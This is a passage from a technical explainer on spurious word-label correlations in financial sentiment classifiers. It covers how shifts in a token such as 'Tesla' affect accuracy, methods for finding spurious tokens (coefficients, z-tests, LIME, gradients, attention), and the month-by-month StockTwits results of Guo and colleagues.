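The rise in attention alone lowers accuracy by only 0.75 points, because it replaces posts that the classifier gets right 85% of the time with name-only posts, which it gets right 80% of the time. If accuracy on the other posts were 75%, more attention would raise overall accuracy. The change in relationship alone lowers accuracy by 4 points. Together the two changes lower it by 10.75 points, more than twice the sum of their separate effects, because the minority group of name-only posts in which the name points to the wrong label grows from 2% of all posts to 15%. This combination is plausible in a market, where one piece of bad news can both turn people against a company and make them talk about it more.

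The measure of distribution shift that Guo and colleagues compare with performance drops captures only part of this. For each token *v*, they calculate how far the split between bullish and bearish posts has moved from month *t* to the next, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They then add up the results, weighting each token by its frequency in the old month:

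$$\sum_v p_t(v)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_t(y\mid v)\,\|\,p_{t+1}(y\mid v)\big)$$

A fall from 80% to 40% has a divergence of 0.33. If "Tesla" is in 10% of the old posts, it contributes 0.033 to the sum, whether 10% or 25% of the new posts mention it. The measure reflects the change in opinion but misses the additional errors that occur when more posts mention the word.

### When the name is still worth using

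A weight that can go wrong may still be better than no weight. For a post such as "Tesla earnings tomorrow", a classifier that ignores the name can only toss a coin, so it is right half the time. One that uses the name is right 80% of the time before the change and 40% after it. If the change has a probability of *c*, using the name gives an expected accuracy of

$$0.8(1-c)+0.4c=0.8-0.4c$$

This is above 0.5 unless *c* exceeds 75%. The threshold is so high because the gain when the relationship holds (30 points) is three times the loss when it changes (10 points). In general, if the name's accuracy is *q* before the change and *q′* after it, the break-even probability is

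$$c^*=\frac{q-0.5}{q-q'}$$

A full reversal, from 80% to 20%, lowers the threshold to 50%. If *q′* is 50% or more, there is no threshold, because using the name is never worse than guessing at random.

The threshold also falls if people mention the name more often when sentiment toward it changes. In the example above, using the name adds 3 points to total accuracy in an ordinary month, when it determines the prediction for 10% of posts, and subtracts 2.5 points in a changed month, when it determines the prediction for 25%. Using it then raises average monthly accuracy only if fewer than about 55% of months are changed ones.

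These calculations may explain why models trained in the ordinary way often get the highest accuracy on shifted data in many standard robustness tests, even though nothing stops them from using spurious correlations. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the tests, whose shifts mostly don't include harmful changes in spurious correlations. For the name-only posts, a fall in the bullish share of Tesla posts from 80% to 60% would be a harmless shift in this sense. Accuracy on them would drop by 20 points, but a classifier that ignored the name would do even worse.

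*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial correlations to medical data and compared ordinary training with methods designed to withstand changes between datasets. These methods clearly did better only when the spurious correlation was extreme. In those cases, the ordinary model relied completely on the correlation and did worse than chance once it flipped. The alternative methods still performed poorly compared with a model trained on data without the added correlation.

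### Average months and bad months

Someone who cares more about accuracy in the worst month than about average accuracy may want to drop the name rather than keep it. Suppose a year has nine ordinary months and three in which the mood has turned and attention has risen. The third classifier in the table accounts for the change by treating the name as a bearish sign in those three months, when it correctly labels 60% of the name-only posts.

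| Classifier | Ordinary month | Changed month | Average over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses the old weight | 84.5% | 73.75% | 81.8% |
| ignores the name | 81.5% | 76.25% | 80.2% |
| uses an updated weight | 84.5% | 78.75% | 83.1% |

Keeping the old weight gives a better average result than ignoring the name, but a worse one in the months when the relationship changes. An investor who bets a little on every prediction might prefer the classifier that keeps the old weight, while one who couldn't survive a bad quarter might prefer the one that ignores the name. The classifier that ignores the name also loses more than 5 points in the changed months, because more of the posts in those months contain no evidence besides the name. A performance drop alone therefore doesn't prove that a classifier relied on the name.

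In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) score models by their average over later periods and by their result in the worst one. One task is to predict deaths in hospital from diagnosis and treatment codes, scored so that 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The method with the best average scored 78.0, but only 64.8 in its worst period, while another method averaged 76.9 and scored 71.4 in its worst. Different methods also came out best on the two measures for sorting news headlines by topic, though by less than a point. The choice of measure can therefore decide which method looks best, although these results come from whole models and don't isolate any one cue.

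Averaging over texts also hides failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined tests on which models that do better on familiar data also do better on shifted data. They found subsets of related examples within the shifted data where that pattern does not hold. Similarly, a high score over all of a month's posts can hide a low score on posts about a single company.

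Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Beyond Invariance* that a spurious cue can supply useful background information if the model keeps track of what the cue currently indicates, which matches the third row of the table. They trained models to sort handwritten digits into low and high, tinting the images so that colour nearly always matched the class. They then tested the models on 21 mixtures, ranging from a perfect match between colour and class to a perfect mismatch. An ordinary model got steadily worse as the mismatch grew, while models that ignored colour performed about equally well on all the mixtures. A model that adapted to each mixture did as well as the models that ignored colour where colour was uninformative, and better everywhere else, including where the relationship between colour and class was reversed.

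The adapted model divides by the old proportions of labels and cues and multiplies by the new ones. For "Tesla dump", dividing the old odds of 63 to 37 by 80 to 20 and multiplying by 40 to 60 gives the correct 22%. Sun and colleagues estimate the new proportions from unlabelled examples. For this to work with posts, bullish and bearish posts about Tesla would have to be worded much as before, and some would have to contain evidence of their label besides the word "Tesla", because even a thousand copies of "Tesla earnings tomorrow" would not show whether the proportions had changed.

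### A change in the overall mood

Sentiment across the whole market can also become more bearish. Guo and colleagues found that the bullish share of all posts fluctuated from month to month. A change in the proportions of the labels is called a label shift. In a pure label shift, bullish and bearish posts each read as they did before.

Suppose the overall bullish share falls from 50% to 30% in this way. The odds of a bullish label are then multiplied by 3/7 for every post. The bullish share falls from 80% to 63% among posts with "Tesla" and from 30% to 16% among posts with "dump". p(y|w) changes for both words, but neither weight is out of date, since the odds for Tesla posts are still four times the overall odds. Lowering the bias by 0.85 corrects every prediction.

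The same repair fails when only Tesla's reputation has changed. Lowering the bias by 1.79 would correct the posts about Tesla, but it would also cut the bullish probability of a neutral post about Ford from 50% to 14%. One has to compare the word's odds with the overall odds in both periods to find out which change has occurred. The shift measure used by Guo and colleagues adds up the changes in p(y|v) without making this comparison, so a general swing in mood raises it too.

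Yang and colleagues classified 12 datasets by the shifts they contain. Three consist of text: sentence pairs, online comments and clinical notes. Yang and colleagues list none of these three under spurious correlations. They assign them instead to class imbalance, where one label is much more common than another in training, to attribute imbalance, where some attributes are much rarer than others, or to both. A classifier may therefore score poorly on a rare group in such data because there were too few examples, even if no word's relationship to the label changed.

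### A change in meaning

A word's label can also change because its meaning changes. According to the review by Garcia and colleagues, "awful" was close in meaning to "majestic" and "solemn" in the 1850s and to "terrible" by the 1900s. Linguists call a change for the worse pejoration and a change for the better amelioration. *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora* (2016) traces such changes over 150 years, starting from a small set of words whose sentiment stayed strong and stable throughout.

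A change in a word's meaning can mislead a reader from an earlier period, but a change in the label it usually appears with need not. Someone from the bullish month would still understand that "Tesla demand looks weak" is bearish, because "Tesla" refers to the same company and "weak" has the same meaning. A reader from the 1850s could take "an awful performance" for praise. Eisenstein regards changes of meaning as the more extreme kind of shift, and expects how often words occur together to vary more between settings than what they mean. However, Garcia and colleagues cite work that found changes of meaning within weeks or even hours.

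The label a phrase predicts can change even when neither the phrase's meaning nor the public mood about its subject does. Yao and colleagues describe how "neural network attack" was at first popular in computer security papers and later became more common in machine learning papers. The phrase still referred to attacks on neural networks, but a different research community had taken up the subject. A classifier that assigns papers to fields would need a new weight for the phrase, just as a sentiment classifier does for "Tesla". Discarding the phrase would be a mistake, though, because a paper's subject is directly relevant to its field.

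## What inspecting feature importance reveals

A developer can find spurious tokens before sentiment about a company changes, because the weights that will cause the errors are already in the classifier. The developer can list the tokens with the most influence on its predictions and look for ones that express no opinion. Guo and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to StockTwits posts, took the 30 words with the largest coefficients in either direction, and concluded that most of them had no direct connection to sentiment.

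### The heaviest words on StockTwits

The table groups the 30 words by type. Guo and colleagues did not sort them this way, and a few could go in another row.

| Type | Words |
|---|---|
| Opinion words and trading slang | bears, bulls, dilution, dump, fall, pump, shorts, squeeze, strong |
| Words found in company names | advanced, caterpillar, devices, kellogg, owens, pharmaceuticals |
| Ticker symbols | imnp, nakd, plx, ptx |
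| Run-together strings | incara, incbr, incbry, incnn, incphs, incsla |
| Other | added, paper, patience, release, ride |

"Bulls", "bears" and "dump" give a reader some idea of the writer's view of a share, but company names such as "Caterpillar" and "Kellogg" do not. The strings that begin with "inc" are probably left over from cleaning the text. If software removes the punctuation after "Inc.", the abbreviation can fuse with whatever came next, such as a ticker symbol or "br", the HTML tag for a line break. Nobody would think to put "incbr" on a list of suspicious words, which is a good reason to inspect the weights instead of guessing.

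Neither "Tesla", Guo and colleagues' example of a spurious token, nor "Apple" is on the list. Ranking by coefficient favours words that appear almost always with one label, which common words seldom do. But a common word can affect many more predictions. In a month of 10,000 posts, a weight of 3 on a word that appears in 10 posts can spoil at most 10 predictions, while the weight of 1.8 on "Tesla" affects 1,000 predictions. The most harmful token is therefore unlikely to be at the top of such a list.

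The published list also leaves out the coefficients, their signs and the number of posts containing each word. It shows that the classifier relied on words like "caterpillar", but not which label "caterpillar" made the classifier more likely to predict, or whether the word's relationship with the labels changed later.

### Rare words and shared weights

Coefficients of rare words are unstable. Suppose half of all posts are bullish and a word occurs in five posts, four of them bullish. A classifier with that word as its only token would give it a weight of ln 4, or 1.39. One more bearish post would halve the weight to 0.69. If the word occurs in 500 posts, 400 of them bullish, the weight is again 1.39, but one more bearish post lowers it by only 0.01. With *a* bullish and *b* bearish posts, the standard error of the weight is roughly

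$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}}$$

This gives a 95% range of about −0.8 to 3.6 for the rare word and 1.2 to 1.6 for the common one. The rare word's range includes zero, so it is unclear from the data which label the word favours.

Feature importance is also harder to interpret when words occur together. "Advanced" and "devices" are probably both on the list because of the chip company Advanced Micro Devices. If two words always appear in the same posts, the data does not determine how the weight is divided between them, so the split depends on the regularisation penalty. One common penalty is the sum of the squared weights. It is 5.76 for a weight of 2.4 on one word but only 2.88 for a weight of 1.2 on each of two words, so training splits the weight evenly. Another common penalty is the sum of the absolute weights. It is 2.4 in both cases, so one word may end up with all the weight. When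 the weight is split, a company whose posts always contain its name, its ticker and its main product can drop out of the top 30, even though the classifier relies on those words together as much as it would on a single word with all the weight.

### Sorting spurious words from genuine ones

Wang and Culotta also started with words that had large coefficients, but tried to automate separating the spurious ones from the genuine ones. They took every word whose coefficient exceeded a threshold in four datasets, which gave between 270 and 366 words per dataset. For the two toxicity datasets, they included only words associated with the toxic label. Annotators then labelled some of the words as spurious or genuine.

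| Dataset | Labelled spurious | Labelled genuine | Share spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90 | 174 | 34% |
| Kindle book reviews | 119 | 100 | 54% |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 40 | 73 | 35% |
| Toxic tweets | 72 | 45 | 62% |

Large weights on words like "caterpillar" are therefore not peculiar to finance.

To tell spurious words from genuine ones, Wang and Culotta look for pairs of sentences that are nearly the same apart from one word. They delete the word, turn the five words on either side into a vector with BERT, and search the dataset for the most similar context around some other word. For example, "It's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive review, matches "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one. The word probably accounts for the difference in label if its matches usually have the opposite label, but probably doesn't affect the label if they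 usually have the same one, as with "Spielberg" and "kevin".

They average the difference in label over the *N* sentences *s* that contain the word *w*, where *s\** is the match for *s*, and *y* is 1 for a positive sentence and −1 for a negative one:

$$\tau_w=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s\,\ni\, w}\left(y_s-y_{s^*}\right)$$

If 20 positive sentences contain "refreshing" and all 20 of their matches are negative, τ is 2. If 20 positive sentences contain "Spielberg" and all 20 of their matches are positive, τ is 0. But if the matches are so poor that they amount to random sentences from a balanced dataset, half of them will be negative, and τ will be 1 for both words. Bad matching can therefore make "Spielberg" look like a cause of good reviews simply because it occurs in them.

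For this reason, Wang and Culotta combine τ with other features in a second logistic regression, which classifies words instead of sentences. The other features are the word's original coefficient and several measures of how close the matches are. In the film reviews, the closeness of the matches got a larger weight than τ (1.3 against 0.8), and closer matches made the regression more likely to classify a word as genuine.

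The AUC is the chance that the word classifier ranks a random spurious word as more likely to be spurious than a random genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.823 for toxic comments, 0.776 for film reviews, 0.686 for toxic tweets and 0.657 for Kindle reviews, where the classifier put about one pair in three in the wrong order. These scores are respectable given that every word in the test correlated strongly with a label, but they are too low for the classifier to replace a human reader. A word classifier trained on another dataset for the same task scored between 0.699 and 0.744, so developers may be able to reuse old annotations. Many errors involved genuine words that were too rare to have good matches, so the method is weak on rare words, which also have the least reliable coefficients.

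### Testing a word's record

Gardner and colleagues examine the data instead of the classifier. For each word they ask whether its labels are more one-sided than luck would explain. If a share p̂ of the word's *n* occurrences have a given label, and an uninformative word would have a share p₀, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

This is the distance between the word's share of positive labels and p₀, in standard deviations. If p₀ is 0.5 and 66.7% of a word's 100 occurrences have positive labels, the distance is 0.167 divided by 0.05, or 3.3. With the same share in six occurrences, it is only 0.8.

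An uninformative word has about 1 chance in 2,300 of reaching a z-score of 3.3, but among 28,000 such words, about a dozen would reach it by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested roughly that many words in the sentence pairs of SNLI, so they applied the standard Bonferroni correction, dividing their significance level of 1% by 28,000. This raises the threshold to about 5. A word with two thirds of its labels on one side then needs about 220 occurrences to pass, and a word with all its labels on one side needs 25.

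The value of p₀ has to match the data. SNLI has three equally common labels, so Gardner and colleagues set it to one third. On StockTwits, where most posts are bullish, p₀ should be the overall share of bullish posts. If that share is 80%, a word that appears in 100 posts, 90 of them bullish, gets a z of 2.5. Leaving p₀ at 0.5 would give a z of 8 and raise a false alarm.

The test selects very different words than a ranking by coefficient does. The words it linked most strongly to SNLI's "neutral" label were "for" and "to", which are extremely common and only slightly skewed toward that label. Gardner and colleagues tested whether trained models learn such slight imbalances by giving them a single word as the first sentence with the second left empty, then the reverse, and averaging the two probabilities for the label. They took the words that occurred at least 20 times and were most strongly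 linked to a given label, then compared the 50 with the highest z for that label with the 50 with the lowest.

In an ALBERT model (a smaller relative of BERT) trained on SNLI, the high-z words raised the average probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a RoBERTa model trained on a much smaller set of sentence pairs, the difference was 2.2 points. Both models had learned the imbalances, and the one trained on more data had learned them more strongly. But these tests used one-word sentence pairs, which people don't write, and Gardner and colleagues concede that a model may treat the same words differently in context. For example, a company name could shift the prediction substantially on its own but hardly at all beside "bankrupt".

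A high z does not show that a word is spurious, even by Gardner and colleagues' strict standard. They tested pairs of a verb and a preposition, where the task was to decide whether a phrase belongs to the verb ("ate spaghetti with forks") or to the noun ("ate spaghetti with meatballs"). "Have" followed by "of" had a high z, but they judged that it was not an artefact, because English grammar almost determines the answer.

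### Word lists learned from stock returns

Stock price movements can replace human labels. In *Predicting Returns with Text Data*, Ke, Kelly and Xiu (2021) labelled millions of Dow Jones Newswires articles by whether the company's stock rose or fell over the three days around publication. For each word, they computed the fraction of articles containing it that were labelled "rise", which is p(y|w) with "rise" as the label. They kept the words with the highest and lowest fractions, 25 to 100 of each.

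They removed proper nouns, so "Caterpillar" could not appear, and set a minimum count that excluded at least 86% of the vocabulary. The StockTwits list had neither precaution. They also repeated the selection in 17 overlapping time windows, each with ten years of training data and five years of tuning data, and reported how often each word was selected.

| Positive word | Windows (of 17) | Negative word | Windows (of 17) |
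|---|---|---|---|
| undervalue | 17 | shortfall | 17 |
| repurchase | 17 | disappointing | 17 |
| surge | 16 | downgrade | 17 |
| mouse | 10 | auditor | 14 |
| valve | 9 | grace | 14 |
| deepwater | 8 | parenthesis | 9 |
| propane | 7 | default | 8 |

The words at the top of each column make sense to any investor. Further down, the columns include "valve", "deepwater", "propane", "tanker", "petrochemical" and "fossil", as well as "reconnaissance", "armor", "warfare" and "terrain". These look like the vocabulary of the energy and defence industries in years when their shares did well. Deleting company names evidently does not remove the confounder, because words that describe a company's business can stand in for its name.

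The number of windows in which a word is selected helps to separate the two kinds of word, but the windows overlap. Each starts a year after the previous one, so a single year can be in the training data of ten windows, and one exceptional year could in principle have kept "mouse" on the list ten times. No single year could explain a word's selection in all 17 windows, because the first and last windows have no training year in common.

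Whether "propane" is an error depends on what the word list is for. Ke and colleagues aimed to predict returns, and they acknowledge that their method does not distinguish sentiment from other information that predicts them. A word list with some odd entries can still work well on average. In a simulation on later data, buying the 50 stocks with the most positive news each day and betting against the 50 with the most negative earned an average of 0.32% a day before trading costs.

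Readers also can't rely on existing dictionaries to identify the odd entries. Ke and colleagues' method most consistently chose nine positive words, including "beat", "jump" and "climb", but only one of the nine, "surpass", is in the positive list of Loughran and McDonald's finance dictionary. Wang and Culotta found the same gap in book reviews, where "typo" is a complaint but is missing from general sentiment lists.

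### Explaining one prediction at a time

Many classifiers have no table of word weights to inspect. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME that needs only the classifier's outputs. To explain the prediction for a text *x*, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple linear model *g*, which has one weight per word, to the classifier's outputs *f*. The weights minimise

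$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2$$

where *z* runs over the copies and π_x(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original. LIME reports only a handful of words, so that a person can take them in.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to inspect a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier labeled 94% of held-out messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. When they ran the classifier on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%, little better than chance. A version trained without many of the suspect words did worse on the newsgroup messages and better on the web pages. The inspection revealed a weakness that held-out accuracy had not shown, but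 the headers may not explain the whole drop, because the web pages also differed from the messages in style and content.

*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) explains how to read a score from a similar classifier. In one message, the word "Posting" scores 0.15 and the predicted probability of atheism is 0.58, so deleting the word should lower that probability to 0.43. This is an estimate from the linear model, and the true change may differ. The score also doesn't measure the word's effect in other messages, so judging a token such as "Tesla" requires scores from many posts.

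LIME's scores also depend on which random copies of a message it makes. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) reran LIME on the same messages to see how much the scores varied. For one message about cryptography, the top words were "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time, and the paper treats all three as relevant, which made the classifier look credible. But Sternlight was the surname of a frequent poster in that newsgroup and Netcom was an internet provider, so neither word would be useful on a message by somebody else. A stable explanation can therefore still mislead a reader who doesn't know the subject. Ribeiro and colleagues had already warned that, with the headers removed, the classifier relied on the names of prolific posters.

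People agree on the easier cases. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers with no training in machine learning to mark words that the religion classifier should not use. Of about 200 words marked, at least half the workers chose 174, and all of them chose 68.

### Importance scores in transformers

BERT and most later language models are transformers, a type of network that repeatedly updates each token's vector using the vectors of the other tokens. Researchers often score tokens in these models with gradients, which measure how much a label's score would change if the token's vector changed slightly. The gradient has as many numbers as the vector, so researchers have to condense it into one. They can take its length, which gives an unsigned score, or multiply it by the vector, number by number, and add up the results, which gives a signed score known as gradient times input.

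Gradients have a weakness that resembles a worn-out scale. When a model is almost certain of its answer, small changes barely move the probability, so every gradient is close to zero, even for the word that decided the matter. Integrated gradients get around this by averaging over a path. Starting from a blank input **b**, often all zeros, the method moves towards the real input **x** in *m* equal steps and computes the gradient at each one. The score of token *i* is

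$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{x_i} f\!\left(\mathbf b+\tfrac{k}{m}(\mathbf x-\mathbf b)\right)\cdot(x_i-b_i)$$

For a logistic regression with a zero baseline, and with *f* as the sum before the sigmoid, this equals θ_w x_w, the token's contribution in the Tesla example. Gradient times input gives the same value. In a transformer, the effect of a token depends on its neighbours, and the methods give different values.

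Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) show in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* that feature importance methods can disagree widely about the same word. They used several methods to score the words of one film review by their importance to a BERT classifier. The token "eastwood", from Clint Eastwood's name, got the highest score in the review from the length of the gradient, the lowest from both LIME and gradient times input, and a middling one from integrated gradients. A developer checking whether the model relied on famous names could therefore have reached opposite conclusions from this review, depending on the method.

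Researchers tested feature importance methods by planting a shortcut in the training data and checking whether each method found it. They enlarged the training data by a fifth with artificial examples containing a made-up token that determined the label. In harder versions, the label depended on two tokens together or on their order. The trained models got at least 99.7% of artificial test examples right, while models that had never seen the shortcut got 50%, so the trained models must have relied on the planted tokens. Accuracy on the ordinary test data fell by at most 0.6 points on average, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem.

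Some of the most popular settings did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while one method that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT. Seemingly minor choices, such as which blank input to use or whether to explain the probability or the sum it is computed from, can change the result considerably. A made-up token that always appears with the same label is also easier to detect than "Tesla", which appears with different labels and often next to its ticker.

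Even a faithful importance score measures only how much a token influences the prediction. *DBR* (2025) applies integrated gradients to each text, computes the length of each token's attribution vector, and treats the highest-scoring tokens as shortcuts. By that rule, "bullish" would be a shortcut in nearly every post that contains it. The procedure may help identify the tokens a model relies on, but it cannot replace a judgment about whether their meaning supports the label.

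### Why attention is a weak guide

Transformers also produce attention weights, which look like importance scores. When the model updates a token's vector, it assigns a weight to every token it can draw on, and these weights add up to 1. However, a large attention weight on "Tesla" does not prove that the name drove the prediction.

Attention weights don't reliably show which tokens matter to a prediction. A weight measures how much of a vector the model takes in, not how the vector affects the label, so a vector can have a large weight and no effect. Weights are also never negative, so they can't distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it. BERT has 144 sets of attention weights (12 in each of 12 layers), and after the first layer the vector in the "Tesla" position already contains information from the rest of the post.

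Guo and colleagues looked for spurious tokens in transformers by multiplying a token's average attention by the probability of the predicted label. They averaged the result over each month and called the 250 tokens with the most variable scores spurious. This measure can miss a complete reversal in a token's relationship with the label, because it uses the probability of whichever label the model predicts. Suppose "Tesla" gets an attention of 0.2 in a month when the model gives posts about it a 90% chance of being bullish. Its score is 0.18. If the model gives such posts a 90% chance of being bearish a few months later and the attention is still 0.2, the score is 0.18 again.

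Attention becomes more informative when researchers also measure its effect on the output. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained the language model GPT-2 on film reviews in which one actor's name always appeared with a positive label and another's with a negative one. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% when the "negative" actor's name replaced them. To find where in the model this happened, they ran it on a review with the planted name and again with a neutral name, copied one component's output from the second run into the first, and measured how much the gap between the two labels' scores changed.

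A few attention heads (the parts that compute attention weights) in the last layers had most of the direct effect on the prediction. The most important one gave more weight to planted names than to random ones, and its output pushed the prediction towards the matching label. Eshuijs and colleagues then used a neutral name but copied in the signals that the planted name had sent through these heads. This alone reproduced 57% of the accuracy loss on positive reviews. They then built an attribution method that traces the label information in such heads back to the tokens it came from.

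Fine-tuning can also change how a model represents a spurious word itself. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) filtered Amazon reviews so that every review with "movie" was negative and every one with "book" was positive. Before training, the words closest to "movie" in RoBERTa's vector space included "film" and "music". Afterwards they included "disappointing" and "flawed", so the classifier head received a representation of a neutral noun that was similar to those of negative words.

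Chew and colleagues score a word by taking its 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning, passing both sets through a reference classifier, and measuring how far the predictions differ. "Movie" scored 67.4 after training on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on unfiltered ones. "Film", which they had not tied to a label, scored 0.03 both times. However, the reference classifier was trained on unfiltered data, which a developer with only biased data would not have. The score might also flag genuine jargon, because a model that learns what "dilution" means to shareholders should move the word closer to words for other bad news.

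### Comparing weights across periods

None of these methods can show from one period's data whether a word's relationship to the label will change, and even a genuine relationship may not be stable. Lukes and Søgaard (2018), in *Sentiment analysis under temporal shift*, found that words change polarity over time, which makes sentiment classifiers less accurate. The effect was strongest in sparse models, which use only a few highly predictive words.

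The obvious check is to measure the same word in two periods, but the noise in rare words can look just like change. Suppose half of all posts are bullish in both months:

| Word | Bullish posts, first month | Bullish posts, second month | Fall in log odds | Standard error | Fall ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 800 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 1.79 | 0.10 | 17.6 |
| Kellogg | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 1.79 | 1.02 | 1.8 |

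The falls for "Tesla" and "Kellogg" are the same size, but the one for "Tesla" is certainly real, while falls like the one for "Kellogg" will occur many times by chance in a vocabulary of thousands of words. If the overall bullish share differs between the months, comparing them requires first subtracting the overall log odds from the word's log odds in each month.

A developer could combine these methods as follows:

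1. Count how many posts contain each token in each period, and what share of them have each label. Apply the z-test with the overall label share as p₀ and a correction for the size of the vocabulary.
2. Train the classifier several times on random resamples of the posts. Set aside tokens whose weights change sign or vary widely.
3. Rank the remaining tokens twice, by the size of the weight and by that size multiplied by the number of posts. Treat a company's name, ticker and products as a group, and add up their weights in the posts where they appear together.
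4. For a transformer, average the scores from at least two attribution methods over many posts. Plant a made-up token in a copy of the training data, retrain, and discard any method that fails to find it.
5. Ask two people who know the market to read each high-ranking token in a sample of real posts and judge whether its meaning bears on the label. Keep a separate list of words like "squeeze", whose meaning depends on the phrase.
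6. Compare each token's log odds, relative to the overall odds, across as many periods as the data allow, and divide every change by its standard error. Use separate periods, since overlapping ones make a token look more stable than it is.
7. For tokens that are both spurious and unstable, swap the word for a neutral one in real posts and count how many predictions change.

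## What happens when models are tested on later data

A large weight on a word like "caterpillar" does no harm while the word keeps its relationship with the labels. Researchers measure the later harm by training a classifier on one period and testing it on the next. Guo and colleagues did this with three years of StockTwits posts, and every classifier they trained did worse a month later. Their results fit the Tesla example, but outdated weights are only one of several possible causes of the decline.

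### Three years of StockTwits, month by month

Guo and colleagues sorted 418,893 posts from 2014 to 2016 into 36 months. They randomly split each month's posts into 70% for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing, which gave an average of about 8,100 training posts per month. For each month, they trained a model on data up to that month and scored it on that month and the next. The final month had no following month to test on, so they averaged 35 pairs of scores.

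They compared three training strategies:

- Train a new model on every month so far. The model gets the most data, but much of it is old.
- Train a new model on the latest month alone. The data is fresh but scarce.
- Update the previous month's model by training it further on the latest month.

The logistic regression and the LSTM (a neural network that reads a text one token at a time) could not be updated, because each takes its vocabulary from its training data and has no entries for new words. The table gives the F1 averaged over the two labels. FinBERT is a version of BERT trained on financial text.

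| Model | Training data | F1, same month | F1, next month | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | all months so far | 62.3 | 61.2 | 1.18 |
| Logistic regression | latest month | 68.7 | 63.1 | 5.55 |
| LSTM | all months so far | 73.6 | 71.0 | 2.62 |
| LSTM | latest month | 67.5 | 62.2 | 5.37 |
| BERT | all months so far | 67.4 | 66.2 | 1.19 |
| BERT | latest month | 72.5 | 67.8 | 4.70 |
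| BERT | updated monthly | 79.1 | 75.8 | 3.31 |
| RoBERTa | all months so far | 69.9 | 68.9 | 0.97 |
| RoBERTa | latest month | 74.3 | 70.3 | 3.96 |
| RoBERTa | updated monthly | 80.4 | 77.9 | 2.45 |
| FinBERT | all months so far | 64.9 | 63.9 | 1.00 |
| FinBERT | latest month | 71.0 | 65.6 | 5.38 |
| FinBERT | updated monthly | 76.7 | 73.3 | 3.44 |
| GPT-3.5 | two examples in the prompt | 66.4 | 67.5 | −1.10 |

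The same-month and next-month averages differ mainly in whether the model had already trained on posts from the test month. Harder later months do not explain the drops, because the two averages share 34 months. The same-month averages cover months 1 to 35, and the next-month averages cover months 2 to 36.

### Large drops with high scores

Classifiers trained on all past months had smaller drops in score than the others, but they scored lower in the following month. The logistic regression lost 1.18 points when trained on all past months and 5.55 when trained on the latest month alone, yet the latest-month version scored higher in the following month, by 63.1 to 61.2. The difference in next-month scores was larger for BERT. Its updated version lost almost three times as much as the version trained on all past months but scored nearly 10 points higher in the next month. The RoBERTa model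 trained on all past months had the smallest drop of the classifiers trained on the posts, but it scored 9 points lower in the next month than the updated RoBERTa.

A model trained on all past months has a small drop partly because its same-month score is already low. After 20 months of equal size, the latest month makes up only 5% of the training data, so the model's weights mostly reflect older posts, and it fits the latest month about as badly as the next one. The score of a model that has learned the latest month well can drop further, but some of what it learned is evidently still useful a month later. If that includes the current mood around company names, the results fit the earlier calculation that a name can be worth using even though its weight will sometimes be wrong.

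The updated BERT had seen the same posts as the BERT trained on all past months, but in chronological order, so the word-label relationships it learned from recent posts may have overwritten older ones. The updated model may also have had more training in total, which would raise its score for a reason unrelated to time.

Comparing models trained on one month with models trained on all past months also confounds the age of the data with its amount, since the latter had about 18 times as many posts on average. For the LSTM, the extra posts mattered more than how recent the data was. Training on all past months raised its next-month score from 62.2 to 71.0. A classifier trained on only 8,000 posts will see many genuine opinion words too rarely to learn them and must rely more on frequent tokens, including names, so scarce data could also increase the drop.

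### Why bearish posts suffer most

The updated BERT's F1 fell more for bearish posts (from 65.1 to 59.5) than for bullish ones (from 93.1 to 92.1). Stale bullish weights would cause this difference, because they lead the model to label bearish posts about a formerly popular company as bullish. But any increase in errors would also lower F1 more for the rarer label.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 posts are bullish and the other 200 are bearish, and a classifier mislabels 40 of the bullish posts and 80 of the bearish ones. Its F1 is 92.7 for the bullish label and 66.7 for the bearish one. If it mislabels 15 more posts of each kind, the bullish F1 falls by 1.8 points and the bearish F1 by 8.3. The uneven loss on StockTwits is therefore not evidence that the extra errors mostly affected bearish posts.

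Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment after duplicating bearish posts until both labels were equally common. The drops remained for all the models they trained. Duplicating a post gives it more influence but adds no new bearish wording, so the shortage of such wording remained.

### Do bigger changes bring bigger drops?

If changing word-label relationships cause the drop, it should be largest after the months in which they change most. Guo and colleagues tested this with the shift measure introduced earlier, which adds up the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of every token, weighted by the token's frequency in the old month. For a token whose bullish share falls from 80% to 40%, the divergence is

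$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.4}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.6}=0.555-0.220=0.335$$

The unit is the nat, which is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

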